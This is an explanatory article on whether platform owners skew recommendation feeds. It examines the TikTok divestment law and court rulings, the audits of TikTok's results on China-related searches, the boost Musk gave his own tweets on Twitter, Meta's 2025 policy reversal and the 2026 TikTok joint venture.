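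Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, describe the Chinese Communist Party's "five poisons", the groups it regards as threats: supporters of the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region), of Tibet and of Taiwanese independence, the Falun Gong religious movement, and the Chinese democracy movement. Chinese platforms may automatically censor posts about these groups. ByteDance follows China's censorship rules on Douyin, its version of TikTok for China, and people feared it would do the same abroad.

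TikTok kept its US recommendation software on servers run by the American company Oracle, which could inspect the code. But ByteDance employees, including some in China, wrote that code. The US government argued that even if Oracle checked every line, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features. Heating, or promoting chosen videos by hand, might be one way. TikTok said US-based reviewers checked every video it promoted in the United States.

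Users would struggle to notice a careful tilt. The government named Taiwan as a subject that China might try to influence in this way.

TikTok spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating an alternative to a sale. It offered to run the US app through a separate subsidiary and to let the government approve the subsidiary's key managers and shut down the app in certain circumstances. Officials refused, mainly because ByteDance would have kept some control and some access to data. They did not trust the company to keep its promises and doubted they could check whether it did.

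### What the 2024 law required

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024, after the House passed it by 352 votes to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18. The law barred other companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it, but did not make it illegal to use the app. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was under way.

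The law required the sale to end Chinese control and rule out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. It set no rules about content, so a new owner could legally show the same videos in the same order.

### How the courts treated covert manipulation

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them on 6 December 2024. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly targeted remedy. The court held that preventing data collection and preventing covert manipulation were each compelling reasons.

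The US government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had coerced TikTok into changing what Americans saw. Instead, it said ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at the Chinese government's request, and predicted that they would try to comply if China asked for the same in the United States. The judges deferred to this prediction as an informed judgment on national security. They also found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction.

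The U.S. Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law a week later, with no dissents. The justices relied only on the concern about data collection. Protecting data has nothing to do with what videos say, so they applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for the government to meet. They concluded that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data, so they did not rule on whether preventing covert manipulation could justify it.

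The court accepted that stopping the flow of Americans' data to China could also justify a ban on cooperating over the algorithm, because ByteDance used that data to train its recommendation system there.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court was right not to endorse the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. The court also declined to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen.

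Both rulings were about risk, and neither court found that TikTok's American feed had favoured China. The D.C. Circuit thought the danger of manipulation was serious enough to act on, while the Supreme Court left that question open.

### Counting hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

In 2019, the Guardian reported that TikTok had told its moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989. TikTok also blocked the account of an American teenager who had drawn attention to the repression of Uyghurs, then restored it. In March 2023, TikTok's chief executive told Congress that the company did not suppress posts on either subject.

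The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) tested that denial by comparing hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram, as TikTok itself had done in November 2023 to answer accusations of anti-Israel bias. The institute, a research group that works with Rutgers University, compared about 60 hashtags in December 2023. It expected Instagram to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts as TikTok because Instagram had more users.

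| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | About 2 |
| US politics | More than 2 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Palestinians | About 1.3 |

By contrast, hashtags supporting Kashmir, a region that India and Pakistan dispute, had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to China's interests.

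The historian Paul Matzko, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised two objections to the study. First, it compared all posts since each app began. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had seven more years to collect posts about Tibet, including during a surge of interest in December 2016. Matzko also cites a surge in 2008, before Instagram existed. Second, TikTok's users were younger, and people who remember the Tibetan protests of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet. The largest group of TikTok's American users was aged 10 to 19, while Instagram's was aged 25 to 34.

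The age of the platforms can't explain all of the gaps. Suppose Instagram has had twice as many Tibet posts as TikTok since 2017, the same ratio as for pop culture. About 95% of Instagram's Tibet posts would then have to be older than TikTok to produce the overall ratio of 37.7 to 1. For Uyghurs the figure would be 82%, which is hard to believe because much of the foreign coverage of China's detention camps came later. Many of the Ukraine and Israel hashtags also refer to wars that began after TikTok launched. Differences between the two audiences are a better explanation for the gaps on these subjects, although the hashtag totals can't show whether it is correct.

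The Kashmir gap might come partly from Instagram. India banned TikTok in 2020 (Radio Free Asia, *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*), but Instagram still operates there and has a reason to avoid angering the Indian government over Kashmir. The ratio between the two platforms can't show which one is unusual. The TikTok total is also suspicious because one hashtag, #standwithkashmir, had 225 million posts, nearly ten times as many as all the other political hashtags in the sample combined. That could be a sign of automated posting or a counting error.

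Critics also answered with placebo hashtags, according to Ibrahim and Girmay. A placebo hashtag covers a subject that the Chinese government has no reason to censor. If posts about a television series that ended in 2015 were also 30 times as common on Instagram, a ratio of that size for Tibet would be poor evidence of censorship. Placebos can show that the method sometimes gives false alarms, but not that TikTok didn't censor posts about Tibet. The same weaknesses undermine TikTok's use of hashtag totals to defend itself over Israel.

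### Searching for Tibet and Tiananmen

Finkelstein and colleagues, some of them from the same institute, used a better method in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (2025). They recorded what a new user would find by searching, rather than counting every post ever made. They created 24 accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024, they used each account to search for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen". They aimed to collect the first 300 results for each term on each platform.

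Two analysts independently classified each result, and a third settled disagreements. Critical videos explicitly attacked the Chinese government, for example over detention camps. Favourable videos included official tourism promotions, denials of the Tiananmen massacre and idyllic scenes of rural life. The analysts counted factual news reports as neutral, even reports about the massacre.

| Search term | Platform | Critical | Favourable | Neutral | Irrelevant |
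|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen | TikTok | 19.6% | 26.6% | 8.2% | 45.6% |
| | Instagram | 56.7% | 16.3% | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| | YouTube | 64.7% | 7.7% | 24.3% | 3.3% |
| Tibet | TikTok | 5.0% | 30.1% | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| | Instagram | 31.7% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 4.7% |
| | YouTube | 12.0% | 13.7% | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| Uyghur | TikTok | 10.7% | 17.0% | 12.0% | 60.3% |
| | Instagram | 84.0% | 2.7% | 12.0% | 1.3% |
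| | YouTube | 19.0% | 49.2% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Xinjiang | TikTok | 2.3% | 24.0% | 4.3% | 69.3% |
| | Instagram | 17.3% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 6.7% |
| | YouTube | 21.7% | 52.7% | 23.7% | 2.0% |

For all four terms, TikTok returned a smaller share of critical videos than Instagram or YouTube, but it did not consistently return a larger share of favourable ones. For "Xinjiang", favourable videos made up about half of the results on Instagram and YouTube but only a quarter on TikTok. YouTube also had the most favourable results for "Uyghur". One of the researchers acknowledged in *my finest hour*, a blog post about the study, that the pattern in favourable videos did not fit the propaganda explanation.

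Counting news as neutral did not create the gap. If every neutral video counted as critical, TikTok would still have the smallest share of critical videos for all four terms. For "Tiananmen", it would have 28%, compared with 76% on Instagram and 89% on YouTube.

The irrelevant results matter more because they made up between 31% and 69% of what TikTok returned, which lowers the share of everything else. When they are excluded, critical videos made up 27% of TikTok's results for "Uyghur", compared with 20% on YouTube. TikTok still had the smallest share of critical videos for the other three terms, with 36% for "Tiananmen" compared with 61% on Instagram and 67% on YouTube.

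### Why TikTok had fewer critical videos

Finkelstein and colleagues predicted that TikTok would return more irrelevant videos, because earlier research had found that the Chinese government floods social media with distractions. But a search engine can also return irrelevant results because it works badly or runs out of matches. TikTok's search for "Tiananmen" stopped after 158 videos, and nearly half of those were irrelevant, so it seems to have had few matching videos. The company might have removed or hidden others, or people might have posted fewer there.

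Some critics of China avoid TikTok because of its owner. Chemi Lhamo, a Tibetan-Canadian activist, told Radio Free Asia that she stays off Chinese-owned apps and advises others to do the same. If many activists do this, Chinese ownership would reduce criticism of China on TikTok even if ByteDance hid no videos. That would be a difference in the supply of posts, not an ownership effect in the sense used here.

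The accounts' stated age, 16, is another possible cause. TikTok's rules or filters might shield minors more strictly than its rivals' do from disturbing videos, such as those about massacres and detention camps. Finkelstein and colleagues did not test adult accounts. Their YouTube searches also left out Shorts, the part of YouTube most like TikTok, although this doesn't affect the comparison with Instagram.

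The study used only the four sensitive terms, so placebo searches would help here as well. If a search for a little-known region of Brazil also produced mostly irrelevant videos, a poor search function would be a likely explanation. If TikTok's search worked well for that region but badly for Xinjiang, the case for censorship would be much stronger.

It also tested search results rather than the For You feed, where the government feared a covert tilt. Someone who searches for "Tiananmen" is already interested in the subject, while the feed can influence people who never thought to look. If TikTok removed critical videos from the app, they would disappear from both search and the feed, but ranking them lower in search might not affect the feed.

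Krzyśpiak and colleagues later adapted the method for Poland. From July to October 2025, they used six new accounts to search TikTok in Polish for subjects such as Tibet and Taiwan, checking the first 20 results twice a week. Repeating the searches for three months reduces the chance that one unusual day distorted the results. But they tested only TikTok, so their audit can't show whether Polish users would have found more criticism of China on other platforms.

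### Whether likes explain the difference

Finkelstein and colleagues also checked whether TikTok users simply preferred favourable videos, and they did not appear to. Critical videos in the TikTok results averaged about 114,000 likes, compared with 28,000 for favourable ones, yet the searches returned 250 favourable videos and only 84 critical ones. The researchers concluded that popularity could not explain the results and that TikTok was probably suppressing criticism.

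This comparison is weaker than it looks, because there can be few videos on a subject even when each one is popular. Suppose TikTok has only 10 critical videos about Tibet, with 100,000 likes each, and 30 favourable travel videos, with 25,000 likes each. A search that lists all 40 will return three times as many favourable videos as critical ones without any suppression, even though the critical ones have four times as many likes on average. To test for suppression, researchers would need to know which videos the search could have returned but didn't.

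On TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, favourable videos appeared more often than likes alone would predict. Dividing the ratio of favourable to critical videos by the ratio of their average likes gives about 12 for TikTok, 4 for Instagram and 2.5 for YouTube. A number above 1 isn't necessarily a sign of censorship, since Instagram scores 4 without a Chinese owner. But TikTok's figure is three times Instagram's, and that difference still needs an explanation.

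In an earlier version of the study, from August 2024, the Network Contagion Research Institute used a different measure, and reported that critical videos on TikTok had 87% fewer views per like than favourable ones. It took this as evidence of suppression. That also means critical videos got nearly eight times as many likes per view, so they may simply have had a more enthusiastic audience.

TikTok rejected this version as a "flawed experiment", saying that fake accounts following a script did not reflect what real users experience. That objection is fair and applies to any sock-puppet audit, but it doesn't explain why similar accounts found so much more criticism of China on Instagram. TikTok offered no other explanation in its statement to Radio Free Asia.

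### What TikTok users think of China

The last part of the study was a survey of 1,214 American adults. They reported how much time they spent on six platforms each day and rated China's human rights record from 1 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). People who used TikTok more gave higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.33. People who used the other platforms more also gave higher ratings, and the correlation for Instagram was not significantly lower than TikTok's.

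Young people use TikTok more and rated China more favourably, so Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for age, ethnicity, gender, political affiliation and use of the other platforms. After these adjustments, each step up in daily TikTok use was associated with a rating of China about 0.18 points higher. The association for Facebook, which has no Chinese owner, was similar, at 0.15 points. TikTok was the only platform whose use still predicted agreement that China is one of the world's most desirable travel destinations.

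These are only correlations. People who distrust China may avoid a Chinese-owned app, which would leave TikTok with users who think better of China even if its videos changed nobody's mind. The survey also did not record what people watched. Most respondents may never have searched for Xinjiang, so the missing search results may not have shaped their views.

### Videos about Israel and Gaza

The Israel hashtags led to the wider accusation that TikTok was suppressing one side of the conflict or promoting the other. China has a less direct interest in this conflict than in Tibet or Taiwan, so even a clear skew would be weak evidence of Chinese interference.

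It is also hard to establish a skew from the audits. Ibrahim and Girmay describe one study that compared 318 videos from the fighting in May 2021. It treated each video as independent, although some came from the same accounts, and one side's accounts had about ten times as many followers on average. In another study, pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times as many views on average as the other side's, but a lower median. A few very popular videos can produce that result. If nine videos get 1,000 views each and a tenth gets a million, the average is about 101,000 but the median is 1,000.

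In their own data from April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay found no significant difference in views per follower between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts, but viewers reacted more often to pro-Palestinian videos once they saw them. The analysis could rule out moderate or large differences in reach, but not small ones. The data also date from after the joint venture took over the US feed, so they can't show what TikTok did under ByteDance in 2023.

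### Chinese campaigns on American platforms

China can spread propaganda on platforms it does not own by running fake accounts that pose as ordinary people or by paying real people. In November 2023, NPR reported Meta's warning that China was stepping up its influence operations on social media. Finkelstein and colleagues cite this report and say that Chinese operators had already been caught on Facebook.

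Travel videos are a less obvious method. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2022 that the Communist Party directly managed some "frontier influencers", who post cheerful videos about daily life in places such as Xinjiang and Tibet. The Network Contagion Research Institute argued in its August 2024 report that these influencers and state media were crowding out discussion of human rights on Instagram and YouTube. The large share of favourable Xinjiang videos on both platforms is consistent with that argument. But the analysts counted idyllic videos as favourable regardless of who made them, so the share doesn't show how many came from a state campaign.

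An outside influence campaign can add posts to a platform, but those posts must compete for attention, and the platform can delete the accounts behind them. The campaign has much less power to make other people's posts disappear, whereas an owner who controls the algorithm can quietly hide criticism from everyone at once. The shortage of videos critical of China on TikTok is therefore more relevant to ownership than the number of favourable ones, which was often higher on the American platforms.

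## Twitter under Musk and Meta's 2025 policy change

The case against TikTok's Chinese owner rested on what a foreign government might make it do. Two American companies offer a comparison with no foreign government involved. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022. Meta kept the same controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, but reversed its policies on fact-checking and political content in January 2025.

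A feed could also look different after either date because the audience or the news had changed.

### Twitter's feed before Musk

Twitter's ranking already favoured the political right under its previous owners, according to the company's own research. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on a chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of other users between April and August 2020, using tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries.

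Amplification is measured here as the extra reach that ranking provides. If 10% of users with a chronological feed see a party's tweets, and 15% of users with a ranked feed do, the amplification is 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, including the United States, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in Britain. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

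Yet when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 users in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked one. In the chronological feed, each pair reaches 150 different people in total. In the ranked feed, the two left-wing politicians have mostly the same audience and reach 225 people in total, while the two right-wing politicians share few users and reach 375. The left-wing party's reach has grown by 50% and the right-wing party's by 150%, although each politician's reach has doubled.

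Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more, but they suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Their results for American news outlets were weaker. The ranking amplified strongly right-leaning sources only slightly more than left-leaning ones, and the pattern depended on which of two sets of media ratings they used.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2021), an independent audit using data from July to December 2019, found no strong or consistent bias in Twitter's feed. The researchers released 15 bots that acted at random and differed only in the first news source they followed. They then compared the political slant of each bot's feed with that of the posts from the accounts it followed, and the two were usually close. Bots that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre over five months,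 but mainly because of the accounts they ended up following.

With only 15 bots, the audit could easily have missed a modest lean. It also measured the average slant of a feed, whereas the company's study, by Huszár and colleagues, counted how many people a party reached. The company's study is stronger evidence because it was much larger and used random assignment. A right-leaning feed under Musk, such as the one Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023, is therefore not enough to show that he tilted it.

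### How the audience changed

Twitter's audience began to shift before Musk had any control over the ranking. *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover* (2022) tracked politicians' follower counts from 26 April to 5 May 2022, just after Twitter accepted his offer and almost six months before he owned the company. Republicans gained about 1.9 million more followers than their recent trend predicted, while Democrats ended up about 150,000 below theirs. In the eight days after the sale closed in October, Republicans were about 818,000 above trend and Democrats 589,000 below. These totals add up followers across accounts, so someone who joined and followed 20 Republicans would count 20 times.

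*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that after Musk bought Twitter, engagement rose more for contentious accounts than for ordinary users. The study attributes this to an influx of people who sympathised with those accounts, although it can't rule out that the algorithm contributed.

Survey data in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) show that X lost Democratic users while keeping its Republican ones. Its users still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, but when users are weighted by how often they posted, a modest majority were Republican. An algorithm that ignored party would therefore have had more Republican posts to choose from than in 2020.

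Researchers happened to be recording the feeds of about 900 Twitter users when Musk took over, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* The news sites in those feeds averaged slightly left of centre both before and after the sale. This is useful evidence against a sudden tilt in news, but the measure covers only links to news sites, so it would miss a change in ranking that favoured political commentators who rarely link to news.

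Data from French users suggest that something similar may have been happening by early 2023. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) used a browser extension to record the feeds of 463 volunteers between January and April that year. For left-wing volunteers, far-right tweets were about four times as common among tweets from accounts they didn't follow as among tweets from accounts they did. For volunteers near the centre, they were about twice as common.

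In 2020, by contrast, Huszár and colleagues had found that ranking generally amplified far-right and far-left parties less than moderate ones, including in France. The change of owner may explain the difference, but the earlier study covered only tweets by legislators. The volunteers in the later study may also have followed very few far-right accounts, so almost any selection from the rest of Twitter would have contained more. Bouchaud and colleagues have no recordings from before the sale that could show which explanation is right.

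### The boost to Musk's own posts

There is much better evidence that Musk changed how Twitter ranked his own tweets. On 12 February 2023, he and President Joe Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* is based on internal documents and interviews with insiders. It reports that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers, and that about 80 people worked on the problem after his deputies warned engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

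By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. The code also exempted him from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed. Some users saw a dozen or more of his tweets and replies when they opened the app. Twitter later reduced the multiplier, but hadn't removed it when Platformer published its report on Tuesday.

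Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said his likes and views over six months showed no unusual boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets. The reporters stood by their story.

Independent data support the insiders' account. The communication researcher Timothy Graham collected Musk's view counts through Twitter's data service for outside developers and found that they rose by 737% in the hours around the reported change. Musk's daily views nearly tripled, according to *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023). Ordinary audience growth doesn't explain a jump that large overnight, and the game that had prompted the tweets was already over. Musk's own explanation also involves a change in what the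 software showed people, so the dispute is over whether that change was deliberate. The insiders' account and documents make a deliberate boost much more likely than a bug.

The boost seems to have been motivated by vanity rather than party politics. Some engineers thought Musk's tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should, so there may have been a real fault to correct, but a fault of that size would hardly justify a multiplier of 1,000.

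For their study of angry tweets, Milli and colleagues collected feeds between 11 and 27 February 2023, almost entirely after the boost. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, comparing 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones from similar backgrounds. Musk's account appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 179 of these 376 people but in the chronological feeds of only 94. Biden's official account appeared in the algorithmic feeds of 68 and the chronological feeds of 74.

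Right-leaning accounts in general also reached more people in the algorithmic feed, and this was true among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Efstratiou and colleagues then adjusted for other characteristics, including how often an account posted material that stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account since buying the company. After these adjustments, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage.

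An interaction with Musk was the strongest predictor of extra reach and was associated with reaching about four more people per 1,000 users. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored politics, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected.

Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and the attention they got from Musk, not because of their politics as such. That reasonably answers whether the algorithm was programmed to favour a party, but an owner's attention might also influence a feed. If Twitter pushed Musk's tweets to everyone, the accounts he replied to could benefit too, and most of the political accounts among them were on the right. The data can't show how much of the right-leaning accounts' gain came from this, because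 Musk may also have replied to accounts that were already spreading widely.

### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to assassinate Trump at a rally. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) used a statistical test to find when engagement with Musk's account changed most sharply, and the result was about that date. They compared the increases in engagement that followed with those for other prominent political accounts.

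| Increase after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Other prominent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

Comparing Musk with other accounts controls for changes that affected everyone equally, such as a general rise in political interest, but not for events that affected him in particular. He had just become one of the most important figures in the campaign, so more people may have wanted to read his posts.

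The figures contain one hint of a boost. By a rough calculation, likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the others. His smaller increase could mean that the platform was pushing his posts to people with little interest in them, but it could also mean that the news drew curious people who didn't support him.

A second part of the analysis compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports that the Republican accounts gained about 950,000 extra views after the change, but that there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. The groups were also poorly matched, since the Democrats were all lawmakers or political leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr., according to *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, Pixel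 Envy's commentary on the working paper. The commentary also criticises the paper for never mentioning the assassination attempt.

The timing is suspicious given what Musk had done in 2023, but no insider or document has confirmed a second intervention. News events are at least as good an explanation. Nobody could check using X's published code, because the company had not publicly updated it since July 2023.

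### What new accounts saw before the election

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 fake accounts on X, from 2 October to 19 November 2024, so that real users' changing interests would not affect the results. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mix and 30 followed nobody. None liked or replied to anything. Together they collected 9.79 million tweets.

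The accounts that followed nobody are the best guide to what X showed new users by default. Ye and colleagues ranked the users X recommended to these accounts by how often their tweets appeared and how high in the feed, then calculated each side's share of this exposure.

| Most-recommended accounts | Right-leaning share of exposure | Left-leaning share of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
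| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

The rest went to accounts without a clear political leaning. The gap was widest among the top 20, so a few very prominent accounts may explain much of it.

X's recommendations did lean right, but the audit doesn't show that Musk caused this. It has no data from before the takeover, and by 2024 Republicans were posting more on X than Democrats, which alone could make recommendations based on popularity lean right. Ye and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm may have moved away from the centrist recommendations that some earlier studies had found, but those studies used different methods.

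The recommendations shown to partisan accounts came mostly from their own side. Musk was among the people whose posts were most reduced in left-leaning accounts' feeds compared with those of balanced accounts. This is some evidence against a repeat of February 2023, when the code promoted his tweets to everyone regardless of their interests. He could still have had a smaller advantage alongside personalisation.

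### Meta's change of policy

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased.

Under the fact-checking programme, Meta labelled posts that fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people. The replacement, Community Notes, copies a feature of X in which volunteers write corrections, and a note appears if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta said a note would not lower a post's ranking, so a post with a correction can spread as widely as any other. Meta also loosened its rules on what users may say about subjects such as immigration and gender.

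The other main change was to recommend more political content. Facebook had shown fewer posts about elections and social issues since 2021, and in 2024 Instagram and Threads, Meta's text-based app, stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow unless the user opted in. Meta was now returning political posts to ordinary engagement ranking. It said it would treat political posts from followed accounts more like any others and recommend more politics to people whose likes and viewing suggested they wanted it.

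The policy change is much better documented than its effect on feeds. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, up from 0.06–0.07% in the previous quarter. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta also said that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half. These figures don't measure political content or false claims, the two main subjects of the announcement. The estimates of views also count only posts that break Meta's rules, and Meta had just relaxed some of those rules.

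To test the effect of Meta's 2025 policy change, outside researchers would need recordings of the same people's feeds from late 2024 and from some months later. The feeds that researchers studied in 2020 are a poor baseline because Facebook began reducing political content in 2021. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used to track public posts. Even good recordings would be hard to interpret, because a new president taking office gives people more politics to post about, whatever the ranking rules.

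Many critics thought Zuckerberg was trying to please Trump, who had threatened him with prison. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably". But in late 2024, Pixel Envy had suggested that Meta was avoiding political recommendations partly to win favour with the incoming administration. Two months later, people used the same motive to explain why Meta was bringing them back.

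### How much one owner can do alone

Musk and Zuckerberg could both make these changes without persuading anyone else. Musk had taken Twitter private and fired much of its staff. Days before the Super Bowl, he had fired one of its two remaining principal engineers, who had told him that his posts were getting fewer views partly because interest in him had declined. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't overrule him.

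In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them. An American owner who favoured one party in a feed would therefore probably be acting legally. The law that forced TikTok's sale would not apply, because it was aimed at control by a foreign adversary.

Users can limit an owner's freedom by complaining or leaving. After the uproar over his tweets in February 2023, Musk promised adjustments and Twitter cut the multiplier. Iyer reports that more than 700,000 people moved to Bluesky, a rival to X, in the weeks around the 2024 election. But if those who leave are mostly the owner's political opponents, the remaining posts will lean further towards his side, even if nobody changes the code.

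Users also have to notice a change before they can object to it. The 2023 boost was obvious because it filled people's screens with Musk's tweets. Platformer reports that views of his individual tweets that month ranged from under 8 million to more than 118 million. With view counts varying that much, outsiders tracking them would have struggled to spot a 20% boost.

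## TikTok in the United States after the January 2026 sale

TikTok's American feed came under new owners on 22 January 2026, and within days users were accusing them of hiding videos critical of Donald Trump. The sale is an imperfect test of whether ownership matters, even though its date is known, because ByteDance kept part of the business and the researchers who looked for suppression in the following months had little or no data from before the sale.

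### Who controls what

The joint venture's founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors with 15% each: Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as controlled by a foreign adversary. Eight other investors share the remaining 35.1%, among them Michael Dell's family office and affiliates of the American investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic.

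Most of the joint venture's seven directors are American. One is Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, which ByteDance still owns. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, also came from TikTok.

| Part of the US business | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Moderation rules and decisions | Joint venture |
| Owning the recommendation algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
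| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | Joint venture |
| Hosting the algorithm and US user data | Oracle |
| Reviewing the source code | Joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Advertising, e-commerce, marketing and the connection to TikTok abroad | ByteDance's US subsidiaries |

The joint venture therefore decides what the filters remove. ByteDance still runs the commercial side, and US officials once said China might exert influence through it even if Oracle checked every line of code. The announcement doesn't mention who may promote videos by hand.

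Gordon (2026) observes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier. The main difference is that outside investors now own most of the company. Sifaoui argues that keeping American data on Oracle's servers, as TikTok did under its earlier plan, changes where the data are stored but not who controls the system that produces them.

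### What Oracle can inspect, and what retraining changes

In September 2025, White House officials said that Oracle would license a copy of the algorithm, according to the Associated Press article *Larry Ellison’s Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025). Oracle has a narrower role in the final announcement, where it hosts the algorithm and helps the joint venture review the code, but the joint venture handles retraining and updates. Oracle can still influence decisions about both through its board seat.

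Reviewing TikTok's code is difficult. In a letter to Presser on 29 May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cited a Justice Department official's estimate that the software has two billion lines. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years, which would mean checking about 1.8 million lines a day. Reviewers would also have to tell harmful changes from ordinary commercial ones, and the same official doubted that they could.

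Updates make this harder. Markey imagines ByteDance disguising a malicious change to the algorithm as an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to either release the update immediately or leave users exposed while reviewers checked it.

Retraining on American data changes the algorithm's predictions of how users will respond, but ByteDance's decisions about how much a comment or a finished video counts would still apply if the joint venture left the ranking weights alone. The training data also reflect the old system, because Americans could only watch and like what ByteDance's algorithm had shown them. That influence should fade as new data replace the old.

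Markey asked which models the joint venture would retrain, on what data and by when, and whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep supplying it. He wanted answers by 18 June. He had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, but he thinks the licence violates the law's spirit, if not its letter, because Congress specifically ruled out cooperation on the algorithm.

### Disputed ties to ByteDance

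A former ByteDance employee alleges much closer ties than the announcement describes. He is one of three people suing over the government's approval of the deal, and he uses the name John Doe because he fears retaliation against relatives in China. The other two own shares in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors. Their proposed petition, part of Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, makes these claims:

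- The joint venture has too few engineers and depends on ByteDance's staff to maintain and develop the app.
- It shares ByteDance's legal and personnel staff, and uses its internal software.
- Its data scientists work with ByteDance employees, some of them in China, to write searches of American user data, and often send back the results.
- The two companies jointly approve new features, including one in 2026 that collects users' precise location.

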